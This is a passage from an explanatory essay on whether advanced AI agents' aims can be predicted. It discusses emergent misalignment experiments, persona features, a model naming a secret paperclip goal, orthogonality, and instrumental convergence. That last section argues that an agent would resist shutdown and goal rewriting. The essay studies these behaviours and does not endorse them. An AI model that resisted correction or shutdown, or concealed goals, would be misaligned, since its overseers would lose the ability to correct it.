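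Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that evolution did not train anyone's values directly. It shaped the genes that build a brain and its reward system, and each person's values then developed through a lifetime of learning. AI developers adjust the trained network itself and choose its training data. Evolution could not adjust people's taste for sugar in advance of sweet shops, but developers can notice a bad substitute for the intended aim and add examples that expose it, as the few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

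This weakens the squirrel analogy, but the argument about ambiguous training data still applies wherever two goals earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues showed that a network may learn the wrong goal in such cases.

The evidence for *alien* aims is weaker. A wish for approval is a very human failing, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that theory had predicted it for decades. Langosco and colleagues also give some guidance on which substitute goals to expect. These have to correlate with the intended goal during training, and they tend to be simpler or to provide more frequent rewards. Someone who knew how our ancestors lived could probably have predicted that we would like ripe fruit, but would have found it much harder to predict that we would invent sweeteners with no calories. So someone who knows how an agent was trained may be able to predict roughly what it cares about, but not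 what form that will take once it has more options.

### Copying a human brain

If designing an aim is so difficult, copying one might be safer. In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has done this. Bostrom writes that an accurate copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after engineers had enhanced it into a superintelligence.

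This would give people an unusually good starting point for predicting aims. Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds, with human minds in one small cluster. Compared with that whole range, the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are nearly identical, though the two people seem very different to us. An emulated forester would start inside the human cluster, and her friends could tell the villagers a lot about what she wanted.

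Bostrom advises caution, because copying a brain, or later running and enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt its values. Even a perfect copy's values might change over time. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 10,000 years in a decade, and no human has lived long enough to show what happens to values over that span. Friends who knew a woman when she was planning for the next planting season would not have seen what she would value after 10,000 years.

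### How much language models take from human text

A language model also inherits something from people, through their writing. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict how a huge number of texts continue. To predict a story well, it has to represent what the characters believe and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that it thereby learns to simulate many kinds of characters, or personas. Later training, called post-training, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. The three researchers work at Anthropic and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

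Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues give is odd behaviour by Claude models. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human would. When they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. They think the model took it from stories about AI.

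Other evidence comes from models' activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the activations for many characters and finds that they vary mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that models have this axis even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can read emotions from a model's activations equally well before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues admit that this evidence may be biased, because whatever a model learned from human text may be easier for humans to find.

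If they are right, dangerous behaviour in an AI system would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly the opposite. Developers have also found that training on human text readily produces human-like dispositions, at least in conversation, which complicates Bostrom's 2012 remark that it would be easier to build an AI that wants only paperclips than one with human-like values.

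But this inheritance is much less orderly than an emulation's, which would come from one person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that the result may be a patchwork that values things nobody intended.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Experiments show that developers can easily change this character by accident through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented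 the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

This is called emergent misalignment, and training on material other than code can also cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to someone who needed money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, another OpenAI model, for wrong answers. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

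The idea that post-training selects a character offers an explanation. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to add a flaw that nobody asked for. After two such examples, the odds are

(1 / 99) × 20 × 20 ≈ 4

which is a probability of about 80%. If the user had requested flawed code, a helpful programmer would write it too. The likelihood ratio would be about 1, and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training examples does prevent the broad misalignment. They add that real training probably doesn't follow Bayes' rule this closely.

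Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features, provide further support. The OpenAI team found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%.

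Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that another AI model wrote from the same material did. So the villains in human writing are at most part of the explanation, and the form of the training data matters too.

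Nadaf tested whether the relevant pattern exists before the bad training by extracting a "persona" pattern from an untouched model with 14 billion parameters. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model produced rates of up to 45.4%. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked learning from the fine-tuning in general. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the difference between insecure code and the security course. The rate of misaligned answers was 1.8–5.2% after the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the course material, which fits poorly with an explanation based on the author's apparent intentions.

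*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that these percentages can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, even when the answers are identical, and that researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) find that the effects vary across questions, but that a model's activations before the fine-tuning partly predict where they will appear. Most of these studies measure only what models write in answer to questions.

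The results are mixed for predicting an agent's aims. A developer who knew only that the training data contained bad advice about cars would not have predicted bank robbery. But the change followed a recognisable human pattern and was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples.

### How long the resemblance might last

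Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the model could be a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. At the other, it could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

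One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. On heads, the model would have to calculate some dice odds, and on tails, it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. It continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds across 50 versions of the test. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

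The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares depends largely on how much of an agent comes from human text and how much from later training. AlphaZero learned chess with no human examples, so it did not learn a human character. Marks and colleagues expect far more post-training to leave more room for goals that belong to no character, especially if the tasks are unlike anything humans do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year.

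A mind with a very large light cone would probably need that kind of training, because human writing contains many characters who want revenge or a promotion but few who manage a planet's water for a thousand years. The inheritance would therefore be weakest in the minds that are hardest for people to predict by other means.

### When the world turns out to be different

Even if everyone knew exactly what an agent wanted on its first day, because its designers succeeded or its inheritance was perfect, the agent would go on learning. Its goal might then refer to things that no longer appear in its picture of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is an agent's account of what the world consists of.

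De Blanc gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it has to decide which states in quantum physics count as the right temperature.

He proposes a method and tries it on a tiny world. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and it wants to stand in the cell at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two maps that lets each predict, as nearly as possible, the movements and sights that the other predicts. The translation gives the probability that each new cell corresponds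 to each old one, and the agent uses these probabilities to value the new cells:

value of a new cell = sum over old cells of (probability of correspondence × value of the old cell)

The best translation that the program found was, after rounding:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Under the old goal, cell 4 had a value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0. In the new corridor, cell 5 therefore has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, so the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

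The same table gives a less obvious result if the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell. New cell 3 then has a value of about 0.5 and new cell 4 has a value of 1, so the agent walks to the fourth cell. That is defensible because the fourth cell is now next to the right-hand end, as the third used to be. But an observer who knew that the agent wanted the third cell, and counted from the left, would wait for it in the wrong place. Neither reading is wrong, because "third from the left" and "second from the right" were the same place in the four-cell corridor, and there was no need to define the goal as one rather than the other.

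De Blanc presents his method as a stopgap that would take too much computation for large models. He also considers an agent whose goal concerns only its own sensations, such as a reward signal. Such a goal would never need translating, but he rejects the idea because people want the agent to change the world, and it might tamper with the signal instead.

Many goals survive a change of theory. Physicists who learned quantum mechanics kept heating their houses to the same temperature, because the new theory predicts the same thermometer readings as the old one. Goals are harder to carry over when the new theory splits, merges or removes something the goal was about.

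### How a growing cone changes a goal

Such cases would become more common as an agent's light cone grew. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that an agent that extended its plans from decades to millennia would have to keep improving its model of the world. Any improvement might remove a concept its goal depended on.

A longer reach can also separate things that used to go together, even if the agent learns no new physics. Suppose Keeper's designers gave it the goal of preserving an old oak wood beside the village, and its plans later come to cover 10,000 years. Over that time, the climate may become wrong for oaks. Keeper could let other trees replace them, move the wood north, or put enormous effort into keeping one valley cool. Each option serves a different goal, but within a single century those goals would have been the same. Langosco and colleagues caused a similar separation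 when they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level.

Concepts can also merge. A woman who wants her descendants to prosper can distinguish them from other people for a few generations. After several thousand years, her descendants will probably include either nearly everyone or no one. If her plans reached that far, her concern for her family would become concern for humanity or have no object, even though she had never changed her mind about what mattered.

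An agent may have good reason to protect its goals from change, but that wouldn't help Keeper decide what counts as preserving the wood. De Blanc suggests that programmers could settle such questions in advance by specifying a family of possible world models and translating the goal into each before switching the agent on. But they could do this only for models they could describe. If the agent later adopted a model built from concepts humans lack, people might know its original goal and its rule for translating goals, yet still be unable to work out what it now wanted.

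## Whether greater intelligence brings particular values

If learning can change an agent's aims, it might change them in a predictable direction. If every mind that learned enough arrived at the same values, the villagers would only need to find out how wise the agent that looks after their oaks was, without knowing who built it or what its makers wanted.

Two strangers who get good at arithmetic will agree that 12 times 12 is 144, whatever they believed as children. Some philosophers and scientists think something similar is true of values, though they give different reasons.

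### The cone of care

Doctor and colleagues connect intelligence to compassion through Levin's idea of stress, the gap between how things are and how they would best be. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek its relief. A simple organism responds only to its own stress. If its sensors also picked up the stress of others, the feedback loop that relieves its own stress could work to relieve theirs too. The organism would then have more problems to solve, over a larger region, so on this account its intelligence would grow along with its care.

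In their diagram of two cones, the yellow cone contains the states an agent could physically reach and the blue cone contains the states it cares about. A doctor may want to cure a patient tomorrow, which lies inside both cones. She may also want a patient who died last year to be alive again, which lies only inside the blue one. She could paint her neighbour's door green but has no interest in doing so, so that lies only inside the yellow one.

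The blue shape need not be a cone. Doctor and colleagues sketch a "futurist", who cares mainly about a few scenarios in the far future, and a "historian", who cares mostly about the past. They also draw a Bodhisattva, who in Mahāyāna Buddhism has vowed to seek perfect knowledge for the good of all sentient beings, everywhere and at all times. Blue fills the Bodhisattva's whole diagram, while the yellow cone stays the size of an ordinary human's.

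According to Doctor and colleagues, a Bodhisattva's care becomes infinite as soon as they make the vow, although they probably won't notice any change. But making the vow doesn't immediately improve anyone's ability to plan, so the size of the blue shape can't measure present ability. They also suggest that the vow starts a loop in which wider care demands more skill, and more skill reveals more to care about. This is plausible, since people with demanding goals often learn a lot in pursuing them.

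However, that argument is mainly that care leads to intelligence, and an observer who wants to predict a mind's aims from its intelligence needs evidence that intelligence leads to care. Doctor and colleagues consider an agent that vows only to know everything, and conclude that it would fall short of the Bodhisattva because a wish to know contains no drive to change anything. So even on their view, the pursuit of knowledge doesn't guarantee care.

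Doctor and colleagues also compare the Bodhisattva with Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent every being from awakening. Māra's concern is directed at others and covers all of space and time, but it is entirely hostile. They argue that his cone is still smaller than the Bodhisattva's because he only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than endless improvement. This is hard to accept within Levin's framework, where a goal is a set point that an agent defends against disturbance. Keeping things as they are can also take a lot of measuring, since a jailer who had to stop a million prisoners from escaping would need to watch every one of them.

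### Being able to care and caring

In 2019, Levin wondered what a being with a much larger cone than ours would be like. He suggested that Buddhist tradition might have imagined one, an individual capable of direct concern for the separate welfare of "a myriad of beings". A human who reads that an earthquake has killed ten thousand people can't think about each of them, but a mind with enough memory and attention perhaps could.

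Levin's remark is about what such a being could do. A larger cone makes wider compassion possible, but also wider cruelty and wider indifference. A tyrant who wanted to personally watch each of his subjects, for example, would need the same capacity.

An agent that cares about more, in the technical sense, may still not be kind. Doctor and colleagues describe care as practical concern, the willingness and ability to spend energy monitoring and controlling something. Feller measures every oak and keeps the deer away, so the trees are inside its cone of care until it cuts them down. An observer who learned that an agent's care extended to the whole village still wouldn't know whether it wanted the villagers to flourish, to obey or to leave.

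Levin's later statements also allow for minds that are intelligent but unkind. *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence* (2025), organism.earth's summary of a March 2025 interview with him, mentions that future entities might have greater compassion and says the interview covered doubts about whether intelligence inevitably leads to empathy. On his Tufts University page, Levin lists committing to enlarge one's "cognitive light cone of compassion and care" among the ways people can change themselves. Doctor and colleagues recommend that engineers create only beings with a large capacity for compassion. Neither the commitment nor the recommendation would be necessary if intelligence brought compassion by itself.

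### Moral truths that would move any mind

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover these truths as it discovers truths of physics, and then act on them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates three claims that this argument needs:

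1. **Realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
2. **Cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. **Internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act in accordance with it.

Internalism has some appeal, though it may sound the strangest. If a man said that cruelty was wrong but felt no reluctance to be cruel, we might doubt that he understood what he was saying. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute a strong version of the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to follow it.

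The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the nature of action. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some well-being, and so, according to Gewirth, must claim a right to both. They can base this claim only on being an agent, so they would contradict themselves if they denied the same right to other agents. If this works, any mind that can spot a contradiction has a reason to respect other agents. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to having a right to it. Feller needs sunlight for its trees, but it can put up a fence or buy out a neighbour without believing that anyone *ought* to leave it the light.

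Philosophers dispute all three of Häggström's claims, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if realism is 60% likely, and cognitivism and internalism are each 50% likely given the claims before them, the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Häggström, a mathematician, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it would be imprudent to rule it out.

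Even if all three claims are true, people would need to know what morality requires to predict the mind's aims. Häggström recalls a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that only pleasure matters. A mind that discovered this would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so humans would not survive. Bostrom suggests, as a compromise, converting almost all of the accessible universe but leaving us the Milky Way.

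We could be confident that a morally perfect mind had the right aims and still be badly wrong about what they were. Similarly, Deep Blue's opponent was sure that the computer would find a good move but couldn't predict which one.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after an imaginary graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where a possible agent occupies almost every point. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In his view, a superintelligence could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

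There are exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very simple mind couldn't store a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong also excludes goals so unwieldy that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to consult.

Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose a driver and a saboteur both believe that a bridge is about to collapse. The driver wants to live and turns back, while the saboteur wants the bridge to fall and stays to watch. If Hume was right, no discovery, moral or otherwise, would move an agent unless it bore on something the agent already wanted.

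Many philosophers think that Hume was wrong, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

- An agent may have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that comes from its beliefs.
- An agent may become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would move it.
- A system may be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and its builders may still be able to make it pursue any goal they choose.

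Any one of these would be enough for Bostrom's argument, so a moral realist would have to rule out all three. A realist could dispute each of them, for instance by insisting that real moral knowledge always overrides other desires.

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a character who helps to show what Bostrom means by intelligence. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. On a Monday, he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he suffers and minds it as much as anyone would. He is indifferent in advance even though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays.

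Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He might compare every surgeon in the country, negotiate the lowest price, and book his operation for a Tuesday without anaesthetic. Similarly, a fully rational agent might have to respond to moral truths, but an agent could lack whatever faculty that requires and still outwit everyone it met.

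This defence relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence". It leaves open whether *wise* minds converge, if wisdom includes caring about the right things. But wisdom in that sense would be little help to an observer. The villagers can test how well the agent forecasts the weather or negotiates for land. They would already have to know something about its values to tell whether it is also wise.

### Whether such agents could exist

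Armstrong asks whether a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal could exist in the physical world. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Someone could tie the signal to saving lives or to counting sand, and AIXI would pursue either with equal skill. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong uses something like it as an imaginary engineer:

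1. Choose almost any goal, G.
2. Imagine an agent like AIXI that has this goal and unlimited resources. It sets out to design a machine that could work in our world and would achieve G.
3. With its vast intelligence, it would design a machine that was as effective as possible at achieving G.
4. That machine would be a highly intelligent agent with goal G. If the design succeeds in the thought experiment, such an agent can exist, even though the engineer can't.

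Someone who denies that a highly intelligent machine could have a particular goal has to say that every attempt to build one would fail, even if a whole society worked on it for a million years with enormous resources and under threat of destruction. Armstrong finds that extraordinarily hard to believe.

He also argues that anyone who thinks all superintelligences come to share the same values has to deny that people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people built one, they could connect it to a machine of human-level intelligence with goal G. That machine would query the oracle about what each of its options would lead to, then pick the best one for G. Together, the two would make up a superintelligent system with goal G.

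Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own options, and it would be odd if it could do this only for certain goals. This counts against the reply, which a moral realist might make, that a wise enough oracle would refuse to help a murderer. Armstrong also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

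The thought experiment about the imaginary engineer is less persuasive to someone who thinks that understanding itself changes what a mind wants. AIXI's reward comes from outside and AIXI never evaluates it, so the argument begins with an agent whose goals no moral truth could change. Armstrong concludes, more cautiously, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

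### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for planning skill but object to how other writers use it. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means general ability of the human kind in the first premise, but only skill at reaching a given goal in the second. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

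They then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general ability, a mind that far exceeds humans should also be better at reflecting on its goals. For example, a woman brought up to count sand could one day ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop. If intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal, it isn't clear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board.

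A vastly improved Go program could threaten people only if it considered options outside the game. Müller and Cannon imagine one that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent with the proceeds of a bank robbery. They ask why a program that can think of these things could never think that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

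Häggström replies that the program could think about all of these claims without accepting them all. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to say no. If the Go program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", then killing all humans without affecting the number of wins isn't bad, and the program would be right to reject the claim that it is. It could also work out that the killing breaks the Ten Commandments, but it would have no reason to care.

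He says much the same about reflection. Suppose a machine whose only goal is more paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

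Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the moral realist denies. If moral truths motivated every mind that understood them, the paperclip machine would acquire another standard even if its builders had not given it one.

Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous machine must be able to think beyond a narrow task, but this ability doesn't supply a new standard for judging goals. Häggström's reply is therefore convincing for a machine with a single clear aim, but less convincing for a mind with many aims that conflict, as human aims do. The woman who counts sand may also be lonely and want to be useful, which would give her reasons to stop. An AI system that learned from the writing of millions of people might be more like her than like the paperclip machine. Reflection might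 then change its aims a great deal, but the result would still depend on the mix of aims it started with.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the moral realists are right, every path ends at the same point, whereas the orthogonality thesis implies that a path can end almost anywhere. There could also be a moderate number of end points, each reached from the goals around it. Nobody knows how many end points there are, but if there were only four, two yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the goal of a mind that had finished reflecting.

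### Possible goals and likely goals

An architect could design a house in the shape of a teapot, but someone who hears that a neighbour is building a house shouldn't expect one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this kind of distinction to the debate. It separates three claims that people often confuse:

- A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
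- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals that are bad for humans.
- An agent's intelligence is no evidence at all about its goals.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support the claim that almost any goal is possible, but they give the other two claims very little support. The post also reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply almost no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers that concerned only what is possible. The samples are tiny, but readers evidently differ about what the thesis means.

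Intelligence and good aims might go together even if no moral truths connect them. Nearly all developers want AI that won't harm people, so if such AI is not much harder to build than any other kind, most AI may be harmless. Or it may be impossible to understand social behaviour well without some genuine sense of social responsibility. The post presents these as possibilities and gives no estimate of how likely they are.

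Such a connection would change the villagers' odds. Suppose the odds are still 7 to 3 that their agent is Keeper, and they learn that it is far more intelligent than they had thought. If Keeper and Feller were equally likely to be that intelligent, the odds stay the same. But perhaps the companies that build the most capable agents are also the most careful, so that Keeper was twice as likely as Feller to be that intelligent. The odds then rise to 14 to 3, a probability of about 82%. The agent's intelligence would then be evidence about its aims, but only until a careless company could build equally intelligent agents.

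### What AI systems can show

Researchers could test whether more capable minds converge on similar aims by giving copies of a model different aims, letting each copy reflect on and revise its aim, and then repeating this with more capable models. If the more capable models' aims ended up closer together than those of the less capable models, that would be evidence of convergence. But models trained on the same texts may agree for that reason alone, so the researchers would need systems that hadn't all learned their values from humans.

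The existing evidence is much less direct. Game-playing programs show that superhuman skill can exist without any concern for others, but these programs have no concept of others. The version of GPT-4o that became malicious after training on flawed code is more relevant, because it had already been trained on a great deal of human moral thought. So learning what people say about right and wrong doesn't reliably keep a model's behaviour good.

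Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar preferences. Convergence would predict this, but the models' similar training on much the same text could also explain it. Some of the preferences were also unwise, such as GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by nationality.

A moral realist can answer that none of these systems is wise enough yet. That may be true, but if every system that behaves badly counts as not yet wise enough, no experiment could count against convergence. Similarly, the villagers would have to know that their agent was wise enough before relying on its wisdom, and the best sign of that would be the good aims they were trying to predict.

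## Predicting the means that most aims share

The villagers don't know whether their agent is Keeper or Feller, but they can still predict some of what it will do. Either agent would want water for the saplings, money to buy land, and good weather forecasts. Either would also have a reason to stop the villagers from switching it off before 2130, because an agent that isn't running can neither protect the oaks nor sell them.

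Agents with very different final goals tend to seek some of the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Relying on this tendency is the third of his ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior. It works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

### What almost any agent would need

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published the idea in 2008 in "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that advanced AI systems would have certain tendencies unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom prefers not to call these "drives", because the word suggests an urge. Most people, for example, file tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any urge to file them.

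Bostrom's list begins with survival. An agent with a goal in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving until then, even if it places no value on its own existence. But this argument works only for goals that extend into the future. A program whose only goal is to win its current game of chess has no reason to outlast the final move, whereas Keeper has a reason to last a century. The further an agent's light cone extends in time, the more confidently an observer can expect the agent to protect itself.

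An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. Suppose engineers offer to rewrite Feller so that it aims to preserve old trees. Feller would foresee that the rewritten agent would leave the oaks standing, which would be a bad result by its present standards. Bostrom considers this reason more fundamental than the reason to survive. For a program that can copy itself, it may not matter which copy keeps running, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

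Better thinking and more information help with most goals too. Suppose Feller can plant on the north slope or the south slope. One will yield 100 tonnes of timber and the other 60, but Feller has no idea which. If it guesses, it can expect 80 tonnes. A soil survey that identified the better slope would raise this to 100, so the survey is worth up to 20 tonnes. The survey would be worth nothing if its result couldn't change where Feller planted.

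The last two items are resources and better technology, which gets more out of the same materials. Omohundro wrote that "almost any goal can be better accomplished" with more space, time, matter and energy. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then build equipment to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the checks had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop.

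He expects resources to become much easier to acquire as technology improves. An agent could colonise much of the reachable universe with one successful launch of a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds.

### Bostrom's exceptions

An agent may sometimes do better by changing its goals, and Bostrom gives four reasons why it might:

- Other agents may be able to see its goals. A trader that really wanted to keep its promises, and could prove it, would get deals that nobody would offer a trader who might cheat.
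- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory but hardly ever affect a decision, so that deleting it saves more than it costs.

People also change their goals knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

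More intelligence isn't always useful either. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers might similarly have less need to think for itself. New technology can also work against an agent's aims. The hand-loom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have understood what the looms would do to their trade.

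Rivals complicate the prediction about resources. If others already hold everything within reach, a latecomer has nothing left to colonise, and agents of similar strength may lose more by expanding than they would gain. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such considerations would affect an agent that suspected powerful rivals existed. His prediction is clearest for a single superintelligence without serious opposition.

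Engineers might also build an agent that sought few resources. *Instrumental convergence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes an agent that can finish its tasks within a limited region and time, and that counts side effects against its plans. Such an agent would take only what it needed. The essay claims that engineers would have to work to produce this restraint, and that an agent would probably lack it otherwise.

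An agent that tends to seek something also may not always protect it. Chess programs usually keep their pawns, but they will sacrifice one when they find a win that way. Keeper might have many uses for oak planks, but it wouldn't cut down the wood to get them.

### An alien machine

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes, with superconducting cables carrying high-voltage current across it. The visitors would not know what the structure was for, but they would conclude that somebody had built it.

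Pipes are good for moving material, and hard metal keeps them in shape. Superconductors carry electricity with very little waste. A builder would have a use for both whether it wanted diamonds or paperclips, even though diamonds contain no iron. Natural geology very rarely produces either, so the structure is strong evidence of intelligent design.

Bayes' rule also shows, however, that the visitors cannot learn the builders' purpose from the pipes. Suppose that aliens who make diamonds and aliens who make paperclips would each have a 60% chance of building such pipes, and that geology would produce them on one planet in a billion. The likelihood ratio is 600 million between diamond makers and geology, but 1 between diamond makers and paperclip makers, as it was for Keeper and Feller during their first ten years.

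The more aims a means would serve, the more safely an observer can predict that an agent will seek it, but the less the observer learns about the agent's aim by watching it do so. To find out what the aliens wanted, the visitors would have to look for a part that only some builders would need, such as a paperclip-shaped mould.

Even the prediction about means is rather abstract. Yudkowsky thinks we can be confident that a highly capable agent facing a choice between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources" would choose the former, but we couldn't say how it would gather them. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue a familiar means in a way no one has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

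### Counting the options

A simple model shows why a wide range of aims might favour the same choice. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads at once to a single room, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a corridor, and one step later the agent can pick any of three rooms and stay there. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the value it places on each of the four rooms independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

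If the agent doesn't mind waiting, it will choose the right door whenever the best of the four rooms is one of those three. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 3/4.

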